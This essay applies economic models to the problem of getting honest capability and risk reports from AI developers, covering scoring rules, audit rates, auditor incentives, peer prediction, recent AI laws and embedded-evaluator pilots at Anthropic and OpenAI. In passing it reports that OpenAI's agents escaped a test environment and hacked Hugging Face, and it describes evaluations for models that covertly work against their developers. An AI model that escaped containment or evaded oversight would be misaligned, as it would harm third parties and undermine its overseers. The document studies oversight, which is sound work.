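A laboratory that wants to look accurate skews its report because the evaluator judges the laboratory by the measurement she infers from that report. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the laboratory loses this incentive if she commits in advance to judging it only by the distance between the published number and the truth.

One such rule pays the laboratory a fixed sum minus K(m − x)², where m is the report, x is the truth and K sets the size of the penalty. Let e be the laboratory's best estimate and v the variance of its belief around e. The error m − x equals (m − e) + (e − x). If we square this and average over the laboratory's belief, the cross term drops out because e − x averages zero:

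E[(m − x)² | s] = (m − e)² + v.

Since v doesn't depend on what the laboratory reports, the laboratory minimizes the expected penalty by setting m = e. In the running example, where a measurement of 30 hours leads to a best estimate of 28, v is 3.2. Publishing 28 gives an expected squared error of 3.2, compared with 4.2 for 27 and 7.2 for the raw 30.

The evaluator's prior doesn't appear in this proof, so she can use the rule even if she has no idea what to expect. This holds however informative the laboratory's own prior is.

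The form of the penalty affects what a laboratory publishes when its belief is skewed. A laboratory that thinks 10, 20 and 90 hours are equally likely will publish the mean, 40, if the penalty is proportional to the squared error, and the median, 20, if it is proportional to the absolute error. The mean and median are the same if the belief follows a normal distribution. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was far from symmetric, so an evaluator of time horizons should say whether she wants the mean or the median.

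Keeping the commitment may be harder than designing the rule. If the true length is 28 hours, the laboratory gets a perfect score even though it measured 30. An evaluator choosing whom to trust next year will be tempted to infer that measurement from the report and judge the laboratory by it, which would lead the laboratory to shade its reports again. A payment formula in a contract would bind her more firmly than a promise.

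### Where scoring fails

Ottaviani and Sørensen's model assumes that the forecast can't affect the state, that the market later observes the state, and that the forecaster has no stake in the decisions people base on the forecast. A report about a dangerous skill can violate all three assumptions.

If a developer claims that its system couldn't help a novice build a weapon, probably nobody will run the full experiment needed to check, so the evaluator can't measure how wrong the claim is. She could score the claim against a later outside test, but the developer would then report what it expects the test to show, even where it expects the test to be wrong.

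Sometimes the report determines whether there will be an outcome to score it against. Suppose a developer reports the probability that its system will cause a serious incident within a year, and a regulator permits release only if that figure is 10% or lower. If the regulator blocks the release, the report is never scored. A developer that believes the probability is 5% expects a squared error of 0.0475 if it reports honestly, and none if it reports 11%. A developer that cared only about its score would therefore exaggerate the danger. One that mainly wanted to sell its system would understate the danger to get the release approved.

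The regulator could remove the first temptation by giving every system some chance of approval and dividing the penalty by that chance. The expected penalty would no longer depend on her decision. But few regulators would randomly approve a system that its own developer considered dangerous.

A laboratory with a stake in the evaluator's belief has reason to misreport even when she can score every report. If each extra hour in the report is worth λ to the laboratory, it adds a constant λ/(2K) to its estimate, much as it would add a constant under a lying cost. If λ is $1 million and K is $50,000 per squared hour, it adds 10 hours. Raising K to $500,000 reduces this to 1 hour, but an honest laboratory whose estimate has a standard deviation of 2 hours would then lose an average of $2 million through chance alone. It would probably refuse to report unless the fixed payment covered that loss.

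### How many reports to check

An audit can avoid punishing bad luck by comparing the report with the laboratory's own records. Suppose that a false report is worth G to the laboratory, that the evaluator checks a share a of all reports, and that a check detects a lie with probability d. If the penalty for a detected lie is F, lying doesn't pay when

a · d · F ≥ G.

With G = 10, a penalty of F = 50 and a check that always detects the lie, the evaluator must check one report in five. If the check detects only half of all lies, she must check two in five. With a penalty of 10 and a perfect check, she must check every report, and with a smaller penalty even that isn't enough.

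False alarms weaken deterrence because an honest laboratory also risks the penalty. If a check wrongly condemns an honest report with probability f, d − f replaces d in the condition. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the evaluator must check 29% of reports, and an honest laboratory's average penalty is 1.4. False alarms are a concern for outside tests of AI systems because their results often differ from the developer's for innocent reasons.

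Without a prior, the evaluator can't save money by checking only implausible claims. Suppose she has the peaked prior around 20 hours and laboratories measure x exactly. If she checks every claim above 28 hours, she will check only about 2% of honest laboratories. With a uniform prior from 1 to 100 hours, the same rule would make her check 73% of them. No claim in that range is implausible, so she must check every claim or choose claims at random. But if she knows that laboratories want to seem capable, she can skip the low claims, which nobody has a reason to fake.

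### Random inspection of high claims

Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, analyze an evaluator who decides whether to check a claim only after reading it. The sender always wants the evaluator's estimate to be higher. For a fee, the evaluator can learn only whether the claim is true. She can't fine the sender or commit in advance to an inspection rate.

One of their examples is easy to follow if we give the evaluator a uniform prior from 0 to 24 hours. Laboratories with systems above 12 hours truthfully claim "at least 12". Laboratories with systems below 6 hours falsely claim the same, and those in between say "6 to 12".

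| What the evaluator learns | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| "6 to 12 hours" | 9 hours |
| "At least 12 hours", not inspected | 13 hours |
| "At least 12 hours", inspected and true | 18 hours |
| "At least 12 hours", inspected and false | 3 hours |

If a laboratory's payoff equals the evaluator's estimate, she inspects 40% of the high claims and none of the others. A lying laboratory then gets an estimate of 3 hours in 40% of cases and 13 hours in the rest, for an average of 9. It would also get 9 by saying "6 to 12", so it gains nothing by switching. A laboratory with an 11-hour system doesn't gain by exaggerating either, because if the evaluator caught it, she would take its system for a 3-hour one.

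The evaluator has a reason to inspect because a third of the high claims are false. An inspection reduces her variance by

(1/3) · (2/3) · (18 − 3)² = 50 squared hours,

so she is indifferent about inspecting if the fee is worth 50 squared hours to her. Her total loss, including fees, is then 45, compared with 48 if she never inspected.

In the best equilibrium for the evaluator, laboratories at the top of the range state their exact task lengths, and for each of these claims, one laboratory at the bottom falsely makes the same claim. A middle group makes a vague claim that she never inspects. If each inspection adds 4 squared hours to her loss, the middle group spans 4 hours and her total loss is about 3.6 squared hours. Sadakane and Tam calculate that liars occupy less than a tenth of the range, however much an inspection adds to her loss.

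A more informative inspection that revealed the true task length would work less well, because a laboratory caught lying would still get the correct estimate and so lose nothing by lying. Sadakane and Tam prove that the evaluator would then inspect either every claim or none. At an inspection cost of 4 she would inspect them all and lose 4, and at a cost of 50 she would inspect none and lose 48.

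Inspection helps in this model only if the evaluator's prior mean isn't too high. If she already expects a very capable system, she finds most high claims credible and has little reason to check them. With a uniform prior, inspection helps unless it is very expensive.

A regulator with legal powers can do better than this, because she can commit to an audit rate and impose fines. Auditing one report in five, as in the earlier example, can then deter every lie worth 10. If she could not commit to a rate, some laboratories would lie in equilibrium, because she would stop inspecting if none did.

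### Paying the auditors

If the evaluator hires auditors to do the checking, the auditors need a reason to do it well. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Good auditing costs more than AI companies will pay, and bad auditors detect nothing. The companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave.

Paying auditors a bounty for each violation they find can discourage them from investing in good tools and staff. If companies behave safely whenever they have a good auditor, good auditors find no violations and earn no bounties to cover those costs. Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor unless evidence emerges that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

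In a simplified version, good auditing costs 1, the payment is g, and the government discovers a missed violation with probability q. A good auditor earns g − 1, while a bad one whose client behaves unsafely earns (1 − q)g on average. Good auditing is more profitable if qg is greater than 1, so with a payment of 2 the government must discover more than half of the missed violations. The government therefore can't leave all the monitoring to the auditors. Bova et al. also warn that when the real risk is low, stronger auditing may slow companies down for little benefit.

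### Comparing independent reports

An evaluator with no prior can test a report against a second measurement of the same system. If two honest measurements each have a standard deviation of 2 hours, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 hours, whatever the true length. If a developer reports 40 hours and an outside tester reports 30, the evaluator should be suspicious, because honest errors would produce a gap that large only about once in 2,500 cases.

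If two reports disagree, the evaluator won't know which is wrong, although a third measurement would help. She also won't notice if both reporters add the same amount, such as 10 hours, to their figures. Agreement is therefore more convincing when the reporters have different motives.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no research team can explore all the useful test scenarios alone. A rival also has less reason than the developer to choose flattering scenarios, though two companies that both want the public to think AI is safe might go easy on each other.

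If nobody will ever observe the truth, the evaluator can score each reporter by comparing their report with another reporter's. Economists call this peer prediction. Early versions required the reporters and the evaluator to share a known prior. *Peer Prediction Without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) removed that requirement.

In one version of the method, a tester states the probability that another tester will see the system pass, once before running her own test and once after. If her probability rises, the evaluator infers that she saw a pass, and if it falls, that she saw a fail. The evaluator scores both probabilities by their squared error against the result it inferred for the other tester.

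Suppose a tester starts at 40% and would move to 55% after a pass or 25% after a fail. If she sees a pass, her expected squared error on the second report is about 0.25 if she says 55% and about 0.34 if she pretends to have seen a fail and says 25%. Honesty is best for the same reason as under the squared-error rule. The evaluator needs no prior, but the tester must expect the other tester to be honest.

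The tester must state her first probability before seeing any results. A developer that has watched its system throughout training can't do this. Outside testers could, but they might collude. If two testers agree to say 99% and then 100% without running any tests, each gets an almost perfect score. The evaluator could make this harder by pairing testers at random and checking some results herself. The evaluator would also have to pay testers enough to outweigh anything they might gain from pleasing the developer.

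### Penalties for false statements

Some laws now make it more costly for AI developers to mislead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

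These fines are small for a large company. If the authorities detect one lie in five, a fine of $1 million deters only lies worth up to $200,000. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, including for giving it misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which would deter lies worth up to $120 million at the same detection rate.

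Courts can also use older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that its safety promises were deceptive, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

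CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Surrendering profits has an advantage over a capped fine because the amount grows with the gain. But it makes the penalty F equal to the gain G in the audit condition, so by itself it deters a lie only if detection is certain.

### Duties to disclose

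SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements limit a developer's freedom to stay silent, but a vague framework may satisfy the law while giving readers little information.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a broader system in which developers would give governments details of current and upcoming training runs. They would share risk assessments, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. The reports would include near misses, which public databases of AI harms usually leave out.

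Only developers that contributed would receive information from the others. This gives a developer a reason to join but not necessarily to be honest, because it could contribute little of value and still read what its rivals sent. The main benefit to an evaluator might come after several years of reports from many developers, when she would have some idea of the normal incident rate, and so a prior for judging the next report.

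### Access for outside evaluators

The auditor's access limits how good an audit can be. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers, which would create a market somewhat like the one Bova et al. model.

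In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, the White House presented a voluntary accord to AI companies. The accord encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or how they would report.

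Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming (covert attempts to subvert their developers), explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why access to a finished model isn't enough. It argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from a company's internal use of a model or from weak monitoring around it.

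Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and publish the results. This resembles the inspections in Sadakane and Tam's model, which test the claim instead of measuring the state. The approach requires claims precise enough to disprove. An evaluator can check a claim that monitors cover every internal use of a model, but would struggle to disprove a claim that the overall risk is low.

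Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor in Accenture's position may lose more by offending its client than by missing a problem. Bova et al. would want a government to counteract this incentive.

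Anthropic also gave employee-level access to six people from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The audit condition suggests that a small team can still deter false claims if the developer can't predict what the team will examine and would lose a lot if caught. The findings also have to reach the public, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November estimate.

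OpenAI announced its own pilot in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs, to help with debugging and alignment |
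| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |

These tasks cover more than a test of a finished model could. But OpenAI and the assessors agree on the scope of each assessment beforehand, so OpenAI knows roughly where they will look. They are unlikely to detect a false claim outside that scope, however thorough they are within it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access.

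The assessors' contact with staff is also limited. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

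An evaluator would want to compare a company's official account with reports from its employees, who also have inside information. Those reports are less useful if the company knows who is talking. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that account, but even an unfounded fear of dismissal could keep other employees quiet.

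Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. If they report no problem in some area, readers should therefore be able to find out whether they looked there and found nothing or never had access to it.
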